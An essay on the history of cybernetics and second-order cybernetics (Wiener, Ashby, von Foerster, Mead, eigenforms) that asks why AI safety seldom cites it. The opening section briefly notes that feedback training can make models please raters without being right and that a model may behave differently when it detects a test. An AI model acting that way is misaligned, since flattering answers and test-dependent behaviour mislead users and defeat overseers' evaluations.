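# Why second-order cybernetics left little trace on AI safety thinking

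## What cybernetics was before 1967, and the question about AI safety

Cybernetics, which began in the 1940s, is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and societies. From about 1967, the physicist Heinz von Foerster, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and a circle around them applied it to its own practitioners. Their second-order cybernetics studies systems that include their observer, so the observer's questions and actions are part of what needs explaining.

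AI safety is a younger field that took shape after 2000 and tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make a system pursue the aims its designers or users really have. Most of the systems it studies are now language models. Pretraining adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. People then rate or compare the model's answers, and training on this human feedback makes the kinds of answers they preferred more likely.

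People therefore watch a model while they make it, and change it according to what they see. The model's behaviour changes in response, sometimes in ways nobody wanted. Training can produce answers that please the raters without being right, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Second-order cybernetics studied exactly this situation, in which an observer alters a system by observing it. The question is why AI safety authors nonetheless seldom cite it.

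AI researchers have not altogether forgotten cybernetics. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book on the mathematics of machine learning, proposes to call the present era the "Renaissance of Cybernetics". It argues that the advances of the past decade are closer to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's programme of the 1940s than to the 1956 programme that gave artificial intelligence its name. Wiener also appears in AI safety writing. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces worry about advanced machines from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing and Wiener to the statistician I. J. Good in 1966. The next name on its list dates from 2001, and most of the work in second-order cybernetics falls within that gap. One paragraph of related work proves little about what a whole field has read, but it suggests that only the absence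 of the later cybernetics needs explaining.

### Feedback and circular causality

A thermostat illustrates feedback. If it is set to 20 degrees, it turns the heater on when the room cools to 18 and off when the room warms to 20. The thermostat changes the room's temperature, and its sensor's reading of that temperature determines what it does next. Engineers call this negative feedback because it counteracts deviations from the set temperature. Positive feedback amplifies a deviation, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and a hum grows into a howl.

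Thermostats and steam-engine governors were old technology by 1940. According to Andrew Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, cybernetics began by generalising the idea behind them as far as possible. During the war, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

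Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned that thought into a classification. (Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist and a friend of Wiener's.) They proposed to study any object through its output and the relation of that output to its input, ignoring its internal structure. They set aside passive motion, such as that of a thrown object, and random activity, which left behaviour directed at some final condition. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful in this sense but not a clock, which runs in an orderly way toward no particular final condition. Some purposeful acts, such as a snake's strike at a frog, are over too quickly for signals from the frog to correct them. Others are guided by signals from the goal throughout. For these they revived the discredited word "teleological", which had suggested a cause lying in the future.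 They used it to mean only control by the remaining error, and applied it equally to a servomechanism, a cat and a person.

They also saw how such control can fail. A machine that chases a moving light may swing too far, receive a stronger signal from the other side, swing back further still and miss the light. Suppose a controller measures its distance *e* from the goal and corrects by *k* times that distance, leaving an error of (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5, the error halves at each step. With *k* = 1.5, the controller overshoots, but by half as much each time, and it settles. With *k* = 2.5, an error of 2 degrees becomes −3, then 4.5, then −6.75. Each correction is in the right direction but so large that it leaves the controller further from the goal. Rosenblueth and his co-authors recognised this pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely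 as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills.

The 1943 paper describes a loop but never mentions circular causality. It reserves the word causality for "a one-way, relatively irreversible functional relationship" and sets the topic aside. Later cyberneticians did apply the word to loops. Hugh Dubberly and Paul Pangaro, in a catalogue essay on cybernetics and the counterculture, describe circular causality as A causing B, B causing C, and C causing A. In a heated room, the temperature sets the switch, the switch sets the heater, and the heater sets the temperature. Since it isn't useful to single out one of them as the real cause, circular causality in practice mostly means asking whether the loop settles, oscillates or runs away.

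### The Macy conferences, 1946–1953

The phrase "circular causal" came from a conference title. Between March 1946 and April 1953 the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation sponsored ten meetings, nine of them in New York. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired the series, and the first meeting was called "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the series, the organisers kept changing the title until von Foerster, a newcomer at the sixth meeting in 1949, said its length daunted him and suggested Wiener's new word "cybernetics" instead.

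Mathematicians and engineers met there with psychiatrists, psychologists and anthropologists, not always happily. The biophysicist Max Delbrück, whom the mathematician John von Neumann had wanted as a regular member, attended the fifth meeting and later called it "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". McCulloch, who had to report the group's consensus at the end, wrote that it had "never been unanimous". By his account, the group did agree that feedback applied to all goal-directed activity, "from steam engines to human societies".

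AI safety later took its tools mainly from decision theory, economics and logic. Wiener and von Neumann claimed at the first cybernetics meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but no one from either discipline attended any of the ten meetings. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, was represented by the statistician Leonard Savage, who belonged to the core group. In 1951 he presented his theory, which uses a single number, called utility, to measure how good each outcome is. McCulloch, the group's chairman, objected that real decisions do not usually reduce to one scale.

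### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, attended only one of the Macy conferences, but he gave cybernetics its best-known theorem, the law of requisite variety. For Ashby, regulation meant keeping some quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances. He analysed it as a game on a table of outcomes, in which the disturbance determines the row and the regulator, having seen the row, chooses a column as its response. The law states that if different disturbances always give different outcomes under the same response, then in a table with *r* rows and *c* columns the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*.

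Suppose the weather can cool a room by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, and a heater has three settings that put back 0, 4 or 8 degrees. The condition holds, because under any one setting, different falls leave different temperatures. The best policy is to add nothing for falls of 1 to 4, 4 degrees for falls of 5 to 8, and 8 degrees for falls of 9 to 12. The room then ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees colder than it started. No policy can produce fewer than four outcomes, because with twelve disturbances and three responses, some response has to answer at least four disturbances, and by the condition those four leave different temperatures. Holding the room at exactly one temperature would take twelve settings.

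Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the result in logarithms: V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K. V(E), V(D) and V(R) measure the variety of the outcomes, disturbances and responses, and K is buffering, the variety that the surroundings absorb by themselves. With no buffering, the minimum for the heater is log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. If thick walls made the falls equivalent in pairs, K would be 1 bit and the minimum would drop to two outcomes.

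Ashby insisted that the law of requisite variety is a fact about tables and does not depend on experiment. We still need to check whether a real case meets the law's condition, or how much buffering there is. The law is often repeated as the maxim that a controller must be as complicated as the thing it controls, which leaves out the part that made it a theorem.

Ashby also stated explicitly that he assumed somebody outside the analysis had already decided which outcomes were acceptable, and that he was studying only how to secure them. He pointed out that a thermostat cannot respond to a door opening until the room begins to cool. A regulator of this kind can never be perfect, because its only information about disturbances comes from the errors they cause, and removing all error would also remove the information it needs to counter them.

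### Wiener's warning of 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered what happens when a machine's goal is wrong and the error shows up too late. The article, published in *Science*, grew out of a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December, and its evidence came from game-playing programs. After ten to twenty hours of play, a checkers program that learned from its own record could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and that the designers may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished.

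Wiener then applied the cybernetic idea of feedback to the operator. "Human action is a feedback action," he wrote, so an operator who can stop a machine must also know in time that it needs stopping. He compared an operator without this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If a machine is too fast for its operators to interfere effectively, they can protect themselves only by making sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener had little faith in people's ability to state such purposes. He warned that a machine trained on a war game might sacrifice national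 survival to win on points.

AI safety authors quote this passage. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, opens its definition of alignment with the full passage but draws from it only the lesson that the machine's objectives must match human ones. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) prints a shortened version that omits Wiener's explanation that the operators would lack the data to intervene. *TASRA* also takes Wiener's point to be the difficulty of getting the purpose right. In the original, Wiener raises that difficulty conditionally, for cases where the feedback loop is broken. AI safety researchers have also worked on interruption and shutdown, but these three works cite Wiener for a warning about goals and make little use of the cybernetic reasoning behind it.

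*Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the article at greater length. LessWrong is an online forum where much discussion of AI risk has taken place. The post matches passages from the article to essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and the contributor who wrote it was "struck by the strong overlap". Someone who already saw Wiener as a source of these ideas would probably not have been struck by it, so the remark fits a community that had reached similar conclusions independently and found his work afterwards.

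### The observer before second-order cybernetics

Cybernetics had run into the problem of the observer before von Foerster's circle took it up. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", without saying who does the interpreting. It admitted that the words were vague, but replied that in voluntary acts, at least, purpose is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. That does not help with the torpedo, which has no physiology. A few pages later the paper again referred to "the final state interpreted as the purpose", still without identifying the interpreter.

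According to the American Society for Cybernetics, participants at the Macy conferences openly discussed the problem of the observer only once. In 1949 the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie raised it as a problem in his own profession and argued that a therapist should stay as detached as possible. Wiener added that scientific measurement can disturb the thing measured. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later sorted the conferences into some fifty units of discussion and filed only this exchange under general epistemology. The first five meetings left no published proceedings, so other exchanges may have gone unrecorded. Still, the Society is a home of the second-order tradition and had good reason to look for early precedents, which makes its low count more believable.

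Mead and her fellow anthropologist Gregory Bateson, both members of the core group, remembered things differently. Stewart Brand, editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, interviewed them together for his magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*, which devoted its Summer 1976 issue to "Understanding Whole Systems", as Jamie Allen notes. *News That Stayed News* (Kleiner and Brand, 1986) reprinted the conversation. In a passage quoted by Dubberly and Pangaro, Bateson contrasted two ways of doing science. He described computer science as "input-output", where the scientist has a box and studies what goes in and what comes out. Wiener's cybernetics was a science of the whole circuit, organism and environment together, and "you are *part* of the bigger circuit". Brand summed up the contrast by placing the engineer outside the system and Wiener inside it.

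The evidence is mixed on whether Wiener placed the observer inside the system. His remark about measurement suggests that he did, as does his 1960 description of an operator who is part of the loop and fails when its signals fail. But the 1943 paper he co-wrote uses the method that Bateson assigned to the engineers, which is to study an object only by its output and input. Bateson was also speaking decades after the meetings, when second-order cybernetics already had a name and Wiener, who died in 1964, was no longer alive. The interview is good evidence that two founding members came to see the observer's place as central, but weaker evidence that the group agreed on this at the time. The published record suggests that most of them did not.

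### Two senses of reflexivity, and what counts as a trace

Mead also told Brand that at a 1955 meeting of systems theorists, she had suggested that the founders of the new society use their theory to plan the society itself. Ashby asked her afterwards, "You mean we should apply our principles to ourselves?" This is reflexivity in the sense of a theory that applies to its own author. People also use the word for a description or measurement that changes what it describes, as in Wiener's 1949 remark.

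A theory can apply to its author, and a prediction or measurement can change its object. The two often occur together, but neither requires the other. A neuroscientist's theory of memory applies to the neuroscientist's own memory, but publishing it doesn't change how memory works. A newspaper that predicts a run on a bank may cause one, even though its editors have no theory of newspapers. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton, who had attended a side meeting for social scientists in September 1946, named this kind of case the self-fulfilling prophecy. In AI safety, when a model behaves differently because it detects a test, the measurement changes its object. A theory of safe AI that also had to explain the conduct of the laboratory producing it would apply to its author. A field could adopt either idea and neglect the other, so anyone claiming influence has to specify which one they mean.

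Answering the question also requires saying what influence would look like. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"* takes the term "thought collective", meaning a community of people who exchange ideas, from Ludwik Fleck, a scientist who wrote about how scientific facts come to be. After the Macy conferences, the cybernetic collective persisted for three decades in laboratories, publications and private letters. If it reached AI safety, it should have left similar traces: citations, concepts, methods, and people who moved between the two fields or taught across them.

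These kinds of evidence differ in how much they can prove. Citations are the easiest to check, but as the use of Wiener shows, an author may quote a warning without taking any of the theory behind it. A shared concept looks like stronger evidence but can be more misleading. Self-reference and fixed points (values that an operation returns unchanged) belong to ordinary mathematics, and two groups may reach them without having heard of each other. A resemblance counts as a trace only if some route connects the two groups, such as a teacher, a reading list or a borrowed term. People provide the best routes. Methods are the hardest to judge, because people can keep passing on a procedure long after everyone has forgotten where it began.

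Because of that last possibility, a simple count of citations could mislead. Dubberly and Pangaro hold that cybernetics peaked around 1970 and then dissolved into many fields, which absorbed its ideas and largely forgot or ignored where they came from. On that view, its influence on AI safety might be large but unacknowledged. To test this, one can trace the citations in the papers where AI safety researchers worked out their own accounts of observation, self-reference and correction. If those citations lead back to logic, economics or statistics, unacknowledged borrowing from second-order cybernetics becomes much harder to believe.

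## 1967–1976: the observer becomes part of the system described

### Mead's address and its title

Mead spoke at the American Society for Cybernetics' first symposium, held in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in 1967. She recalled that the Macy group had wanted a language abstract enough for people from many disciplines to work together on human problems, and had expected real interdisciplinary research to follow. "Instead, the whole thing fragmented," she said, as quoted in the American Society for Cybernetics' *A quote from Margaret Mead's 1967 'Cybernetics of Cybernetics'*.

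Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, was in the audience. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Oral History of Klaus Krippendorff* (2017) traces his later turn toward second-order cybernetics to Mead's talk. In *Cybernetics's Reflexive Turns* (2008), Krippendorff reports that when he reread the talk, he found that much of it concerned computers and politics. Mead feared that the Soviet Union might become "totally cyberneticized", with thousands of linked computers controlling everything inside its borders. Krippendorff thinks she was asking cyberneticians to accept responsibility for what their systems were doing to society. In *A (Cybernetic) Musing* (2000), Glanville remembers the address as an argument against a machine takeover, but in the passages Krippendorff quotes, the danger comes from a government using the machines.

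At the end Mead wanted the members of the society she was addressing to consider "what in thunder we are founding" (American Society for Cybernetics, 2010). She asked how many members they wanted and from which groups, how they would avoid growing steadily older until young people no longer wanted to join, and whether they should plan for the society to die in ten years. She was repeating the suggestion that the systems theorists had laughed at in 1955. Sweeting (2025), in *Planning Organizations in Relation to Their Purposes*, thinks the idea may go back to a letter that Bateson wrote her from Ceylon in December 1944 about founding a training programme in anthropology. Bateson wanted to admit newcomers slowly, in proportion to the existing members, because a group's members and its culture shape each other. He thought too many newcomers at once would destroy the way of thinking that the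 programme existed to pass on.

Von Foerster edited the proceedings. Mead rarely gave her talks titles, and she was away on fieldwork when he tried to get one from her, so he chose it himself. He called the talk "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" because it had struck him that she was "speaking about cybernetics in a cybernetical way". He later told Krippendorff that he had clarified Mead's "somewhat confused ideas". Krippendorff suspects that her ideas were just different from von Foerster's, and Sweeting finds her proposal broader and more practical than what von Foerster made of it. The surviving passages support them. Mead's questions concern membership, growth and the effects of computers on society, whereas von Foerster became interested in how a single observer comes to know anything.

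### The brain that writes a theory of the brain

Von Foerster ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. According to *Second-order cybernetics* (Scott, 2021), he first distinguished first-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observing systems, in 1974. Krippendorff notes that the 1974 book hardly went beyond these definitions. Much of the argument for them came later, in talks and interviews. The fullest version is *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (von Foerster, 1991), a lecture he gave to a congress of family therapists in Paris.

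Von Foerster reasoned that since only a brain can write a theory of the brain, a theory that aims to explain everything brains do must also explain the writing of theories, and so account for its own author. A general theory of control and communication must likewise cover the cybernetician, because observing a system, modeling it and trying to steer it also involve control and communication. He saw no need for a third order, since applying a theory to itself again would add nothing if it already applied to itself.

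Others had been close to this idea. McCulloch suggested in 1945 that physicists should account for themselves in the terms of physics, and thought that doing so would turn them into neurophysiologists. Ross Ashby wrote in his journal, some twenty years before von Foerster drew his distinction, that since he had to think with a mammalian brain he would probably "find in the world only what it lets me find". Mick Ashby (2022), in *Problems with Abstract Observers and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm*, quotes the entry. (He is the archivist of Ross Ashby's papers and appears again below as a critic.)

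Von Foerster's argument depends on the word "everything", so its conclusion applies only to theories that claim to be complete. A theory of the eye can be good without explaining the eyesight of the anatomist who wrote it. Even a complete theory need not contain a copy of itself. A general account of how people form hypotheses covers the person who proposed it without describing that person separately. The requirement is still a useful check. If a theory implied that brains can only repeat what someone has taught them, the existence of the theory would count against it.

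### Objectivity and responsibility

Many scientists would reply that an author's brain has no bearing on whether the theory is true. Von Foerster attacked the rule behind this reply, which he stated as "The properties of the observer shall not enter the description of his observations." He argued that observing and describing are properties of an observer, so anyone who followed the rule would have no observation or description left. He admitted that he was giving the rule in its "most brutal form", and it is hard to find a scientist who holds it in that form. Scientists usually ask that a description not depend on which competent person made it. A thermometer reading meets this standard if a second person gets the same number, even though both readings require an observer.

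He had a better argument. The environment "contains no information", wrote von Foerster, in *Notes on an Epistemology for Living Things* (reprinted in his collected essays of 2003), and a later talk in the same collection, "Disorder/Order", has an example that makes this less strange than it sounds. He challenged his audience to find a rule that generates the sequence

8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0.

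Written as numerals, the digits 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0 seem to follow no rule, and the shortest way to describe them is to list them. Spelled out in English, they are in alphabetical order. Von Foerster measured order by the shortness of the description. Because the length of a description depends on the language, and people invent languages, he concluded that order and disorder are inventions too.

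The example is good evidence for observer-dependence, the claim that a description depends partly on the observer and the distinctions that observer draws. It doesn't show that observers invent order. Once someone has chosen English spelling, the spelling determines whether the list is alphabetical, and swapping two of the digits would break the order. The choice of language also matters less as sequences get longer. Ray Solomonoff and Andrei Kolmogorov showed in the 1960s that if we describe a sequence by the shortest program that prints it, changing from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the program's length by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence is.

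Von Foerster's main complaint about objectivity was ethical. He said that if an author wrote "I observed that", a journal editor would change it to "It can be observed that", and that this change avoided responsibility, because an "it" cannot be responsible for anything. In the Paris lecture he connected this with a distinction between decidable and undecidable questions. The rules for asking a decidable question, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2, fix its answer in advance. Undecidable questions have no such rules, and he held that "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." Since nothing compels us to answer them in a particular way, we are responsible for the answers we give.

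For von Foerster, the most important undecidable question was whether he was apart from the universe, watching it as if through a peephole, or part of it, so that whatever he did changed both himself and the universe. Someone who claims merely to observe has already chosen the first answer, usually without noticing. Von Foerster compared this to officials saying they were told to do something or had no choice. People who think of themselves as apart tell others "Thou shalt", which he called a moral code, while people who think of themselves as participants can only tell themselves "I shall", which he called ethics. His own rule was to always act so as to increase the number of choices.

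Part of this holds without the metaphysics. One of von Foerster's examples was an expert who has to say whether a murderer was insane. He is right that the expert is responsible for the verdict and cannot attribute it to the facts alone. But he also said that the truth of the matter was unknowable, which does not follow and would make the expert's job rather pointless. An expert who is responsible for a verdict has to examine the evidence properly. The rule about choices is also incomplete, since it does not specify whose choices to count when giving one person more choices leaves another with fewer.

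### Maturana's observer and von Glasersfeld's constructivism

Von Foerster took the idea of the observer partly from the Chilean neurophysiologist Humberto Maturana, whose maxim was "Anything said is said by an observer." Von Foerster added that anything said is also said *to* an observer, so a description involves at least two people and the language they share.

Maturana also gave the observer a biological basis. With the biologist Francisco Varela, he developed the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system continually produces the parts it needs to keep producing itself. A cell's chemistry, for example, builds the enzymes and membrane that keep the chemistry going. The cell takes in matter and energy from outside, but its own organisation determines what it does with them. Maturana and Varela thought the nervous system was similar, in that outside events disturb it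 but its structure at that moment determines how it responds. On this view, an observer can never compare a description directly with the world, because the observer has access to the world only through the nervous system.

Maturana and von Foerster meant slightly different things by "observer". Leydesdorff (2009), in *The Biological Metaphor of a Second-Order Observer and the Sociological Discourse*, points out that Maturana was explaining how living things come to be observers, whereas von Foerster assumed an observer in order to analyse observation at all. Biologists can investigate Maturana's account, but it's less clear what anyone could investigate about von Foerster's.

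Ernst von Glasersfeld, an educational psychologist influenced by Jean Piaget's work on child development, turned these ideas into a theory of knowledge he called radical constructivism. He held that people build their knowledge from experience, and that the test of it is viability, meaning whether it works for the person who relies on it. Someone who crosses a dark room every night without hitting the furniture has viable knowledge of the room, but they may be quite wrong about what they are walking around, and other routes might work as well.

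All these theories apply to their own authors, but they offer much less on the other kind of reflexivity, where a description changes what it describes. Krippendorff points out that living things existed long before anyone thought of autopoiesis in the 1970s, and that nobody supposes the concept has changed them. Von Foerster said that he changed the universe whenever he acted, but he had no theory of how describing a particular system would alter it. These theories provided a vocabulary for discussing what happens when a subject learns that it is being observed, but few methods for studying it.

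### Eigenforms and fixed points

Von Foerster's account of objects is the most mathematical idea in second-order cybernetics. He presented it in "Objects: Tokens for (Eigen-)Behaviors", a paper given in Geneva on 29 June 1976 at the celebration of Piaget's eightieth birthday. The account relies on fixed points, the values that an operation returns unchanged (f(x) = x).

Von Foerster's first example was the operation "divide by two and add one". Starting from 10, it gives 6, then 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on toward 2. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, again approaching 2. The reason is easy to see if we look at the distance from 2. Since

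(x/2 + 1) − 2 = (x − 2)/2,

each step halves that distance. From 10 it goes 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, and it shrinks toward zero from any starting number. The number 2 itself stays where it is, because half of 2 plus 1 is 2.

Other operations behave differently. The last one in the table, also von Foerster's, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the cosine of x.

| Operation | First values from a start of 10 | Fixed point |
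|---|---|---|
| x/2 + 1 | 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 | 2, approached from every start |
| x + 1 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | None |
| 1 − x | 10, −9, 10, −9, 10, −9 | 0.5, but every other start alternates |
| e^(cos x) | 10, 0.43, 2.48, 0.45, 2.46, 0.46 | About 1.303, but nearby values move away from it |

Repeating the last operation leads to a steady alternation between about 2.445 and 0.464. The operation has a fixed point, but the slightest disturbance sends the values away from it and toward the alternating pair. A process can therefore have a fixed point and never settle on it. The operation 1 − x also illustrates the paradox that von Foerster thought had frightened scientists away from self-reference. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the value of the sentence "This sentence is false" must satisfy v = 1 − v, and neither 0 nor 1 does. If we keep re-evaluating the sentence, its value alternates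 between true and false forever.

In the 1976 paper, the operation is whatever a creature does between one observation and the next. Its sensations depend on its movements, s = S(m), and its movements depend on its sensations, m = M(s). Together these give s = S(M(s)), so a sensation that the loop leaves unchanged is a fixed point. Von Foerster proposed that what we call an object is a token for a stable behaviour of this kind. When someone turns a cup over in their hands, the views and pressures keep changing, but the handling settles into a pattern that the person can resume whenever they like, and "cup" is the name for that pattern. Such an object is called an eigenform (*eigen* is German for "own"). The mathematician Louis Kauffman writes the idea as O(A) = A, where O is the observer and A the object, and *Reflexivity and Eigenform* (Kauffman 2009) calls this the most schematic description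 possible.

The final value, 2, depends on the operation and not on the starting number, so someone who saw only the 2 could not tell whether the process began at 10 or at 1. When a repeated procedure keeps giving a stable answer, the stability may come from the procedure and tell us little about the input.

The step from numbers to cups is still an analogy. Von Foerster himself wrote that he had made the point "only suggestively" and that a rigorous version would take more time and space. It would have to specify the operation involved in handling a cup, the values the operation works on, and why it should settle. His paper gives none of these for any real perception. He also claims that fixed points are always separate from one another, as objects are, because small disturbances die away. That is true of "divide by two and add one" but not in general. Taking the absolute value of a number,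 for example, leaves every positive number unchanged, so its fixed points form a continuous range.

Kauffman considers a domain in which every object is also an operation that can act on any object, itself included, and proves that every operation F then has a fixed point. He defines an operation G that turns any x into F(xx), where xx means x acting on itself. When G acts on itself, the result is GG = F(GG), so GG is a fixed point of F. This is consistent with the table, where x + 1 has no fixed point, because the proof only guarantees one within a domain of this special kind, and ordinary numbers are not such a domain. The endless expression 1 + (1 + (1 + …)) looks the same after we put another "1 +" in front of it, but it isn't a number.

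Treating such expressions as numbers can give badly wrong answers. If x = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, then x = 1 + 2x, which gives x = −1, although the first four terms already add up to 15. In the abstract of his talk *Eigenform*, Kauffman calls it "enlightening and frustrating" that every recursion has a fixed point at the abstract level. If every process has an eigenform by construction, calling a cup an eigenform does not explain why the cup is stable when a soap bubble is not. To explain that, we would need to know whether the particular process settles, as the one in the first row of the table does.

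Rocha (1996), in *Eigenbehavior and Symbols*, argues that self-organisation alone is not rich enough to simulate systems that evolve and learn, and that second-order cybernetics also needs a full concept of the symbol. This bears on von Foerster's word "token", because the number 2 is stable under his operation but stability does not make it stand for anything.

### Relativism and the difference between "depends on observers" and "anything goes"

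Critics of second-order cybernetics often suspect it of relativism, the view that no description is better than any other. Some of its supporters have come close to this view. Heylighen, Cilliers and Gershenson write in *Complexity and Philosophy* that cybernetics implies that agents with different inputs and outputs will form different pictures of the world, and that "There is no objective way to determine whose view is right." Von Foerster told his Paris audience about a friend who grew up in Marrakesh between the Jewish and the Arabic quarters. The friend said that both sides were right, and that "The problem is not truth" but trust.

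The claim that descriptions depend on observers, through their senses, their language and the questions they ask, does not imply that an observer may describe things in any way at all. Von Foerster's arithmetic shows why. Whatever number we start with, repeatedly dividing by two and adding one leads toward 2, while repeatedly dividing by two and adding two leads toward 4. We can choose the operation, but that choice determines the result. In the same way, a doctor and an accountant will describe a hospital differently, but either can get the number of beds wrong.

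The equation for perception supports the same point about the world. In s = S(M(s)), M is how the creature responds to what it senses, and S is how its movements change its sensations, which depends on what is in front of it. If we replace the cup with a hot coal, S changes. The fixed point depends on both the creature and its surroundings, so the mathematics gives no reason to leave the surroundings out. Kauffman, at least, keeps them in, writing in a separate essay, *Eigenform - An Introduction*, that the theory is "not to deny an underlying reality" that is the source of objects.

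Von Foerster was less clear about this. After "Disorder/Order", the neuroscientist Karl Pribram said that he agreed with all of it but asked why things in his laboratory surprised him when he knew how they were supposed to go. "You are a very inventive character," von Foerster answered, "you even invent your surprises." He added that people notice surprising things when they stop being preoccupied with explanations. That may explain why Pribram noticed the result, but he had asked why it differed from what he expected. Von Glasersfeld's idea of viability gives a better answer. We construct our expectations, and some of them fail because the world does not allow them, just as someone crossing a dark room may walk into a chair.

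A related worry is solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. If objects are stable patterns in an observer's behaviour, they seem to belong to that observer alone. Von Foerster replied that objects become objective when an observer assumes that there are other observers like himself, who assume the same about him. They can then use the same token for their separate experiences. Kauffman frames the reply in terms of operators and sees no solipsism to the extent that people share them. These replies describe what agreement consists of, but they don't explain why people share operators. The obvious explanation is that people have similar bodies and live in the same world, but strict constructivists had hoped to avoid relying on facts of that kind.

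### Self-refutation

The claim that descriptions depend on observers applies to itself without contradiction. Somebody stated it, in a particular language and for a purpose, and it can still be correct. It therefore escapes an old objection to relativism, which is aimed at the claim that no statement is objectively true. If that claim is objectively true, it is an exception to itself, and if it isn't, people who disagree have no reason to accept it.

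Von Foerster defended his stronger position differently. He said that whether we are apart from the universe or part of it was undecidable in principle, so he was announcing a choice and taking responsibility for it. That is consistent, but it means he can't tell a scientist who chooses differently that she is mistaken. He didn't always accept this limit. In the same lecture he called the principle of objectivity nonsensical, and he credited advances in neurophysiology with making the turn toward the observer possible. If those advances are evidence for his view, then evidence can bear on the question.

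### Few testable results

Second-order cybernetics was criticized for producing little that anyone could test, and this complaint probably did the most to limit its readership. *Cybernetics* (1996), a page in the online notebooks of the statistician Cosma Shalizi, describes cybernetics as a science that dissolved into the others and left behind, among other things, a "peculiarly navel-gazing sub-sect of systems theory". In a note added in 2021, Shalizi called this a little harsh. He no longer believed that other fields had already absorbed ideas such as the need for an effective feedback channel, but he did not revise his opinion of the sub-sect.

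People inside the tradition have made similar complaints. Leydesdorff writes that the idea of a "second-order observer" in sociology led to philosophical discussions that distracted from empirical research. Because different observers of the same social system will report different things, he proposes treating the range of their reports as an expectation with a stated uncertainty and testing it against new observations. Krippendorff objects that second-order cybernetics still treats people as spectators who describe their experience, when they are also users and designers who learn about systems by changing them.

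Mick Ashby thinks the trouble began with the word "observer", because it leaves out the purpose of observing. Someone who observes a system to build a model of it is a modeller, and someone who checks whether it breaks any laws is an auditor. The purpose determines what they need to look at, so without it we can say almost nothing about what they should do. In his view, von Foerster's 1974 definitions split cybernetics into a science of regulation and a philosophy of cybernetics, and the philosophy came to dominate. Ashby has a rival theory to promote, but his criticism holds without it. The criticism also fits the Paris lecture, in which the observer takes responsibility for choices but has no particular system to regulate.

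Defenders usually reply that critics ask for the wrong kind of result. Glanville holds that scientists invent explanations rather than discover them, and he describes second-order cybernetics as the conscience of cybernetics, the place where cyberneticians examine their own assumptions. A field can reasonably keep a few people for that job. But Glanville admitted that second-order cyberneticians had done badly at reaching anyone else. He reported that the head of Britain's only university department of cybernetics was unaware of their views, and that he and they published in different journals.

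Glanville did claim one practical benefit for second-order cybernetics, calling it "an answer to at least the doomsday scenario" in which machines take over. He argued that people fear this because they think of control as something one party does to another. In a feedback loop, he reasoned, each side controls the other, so people who understand this can treat machines as partners. But two parties can influence each other without both benefiting, as an angler and a hooked fish do. Wiener had warned in 1960 that an operator may learn too late what a fast machine has done, and nothing in Glanville's argument would help that operator notice the problem sooner.

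## 1956–1982: what tests can show about a machine with hidden states

One part of cybernetics did produce results that an operator could use. It deals with how much someone can learn about a machine by giving it inputs and watching its outputs, without opening it. Most people who test a language model are in the same position. The main theorems date from 1956, eleven years before Mead's address. Von Foerster and Glanville later drew much broader conclusions from this work, some of which do not follow.

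### Ashby's black box

Electrical engineers had a standard puzzle in which they had to work out what was inside a sealed box with terminals for input and output. Ross Ashby gave this "black box" a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Sometimes the box was real, as when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without breaking the seal, whether to repair or scrap it. Ashby thought a doctor examining a patient with brain damage was in much the same position, and so was a child learning to work a door handle.

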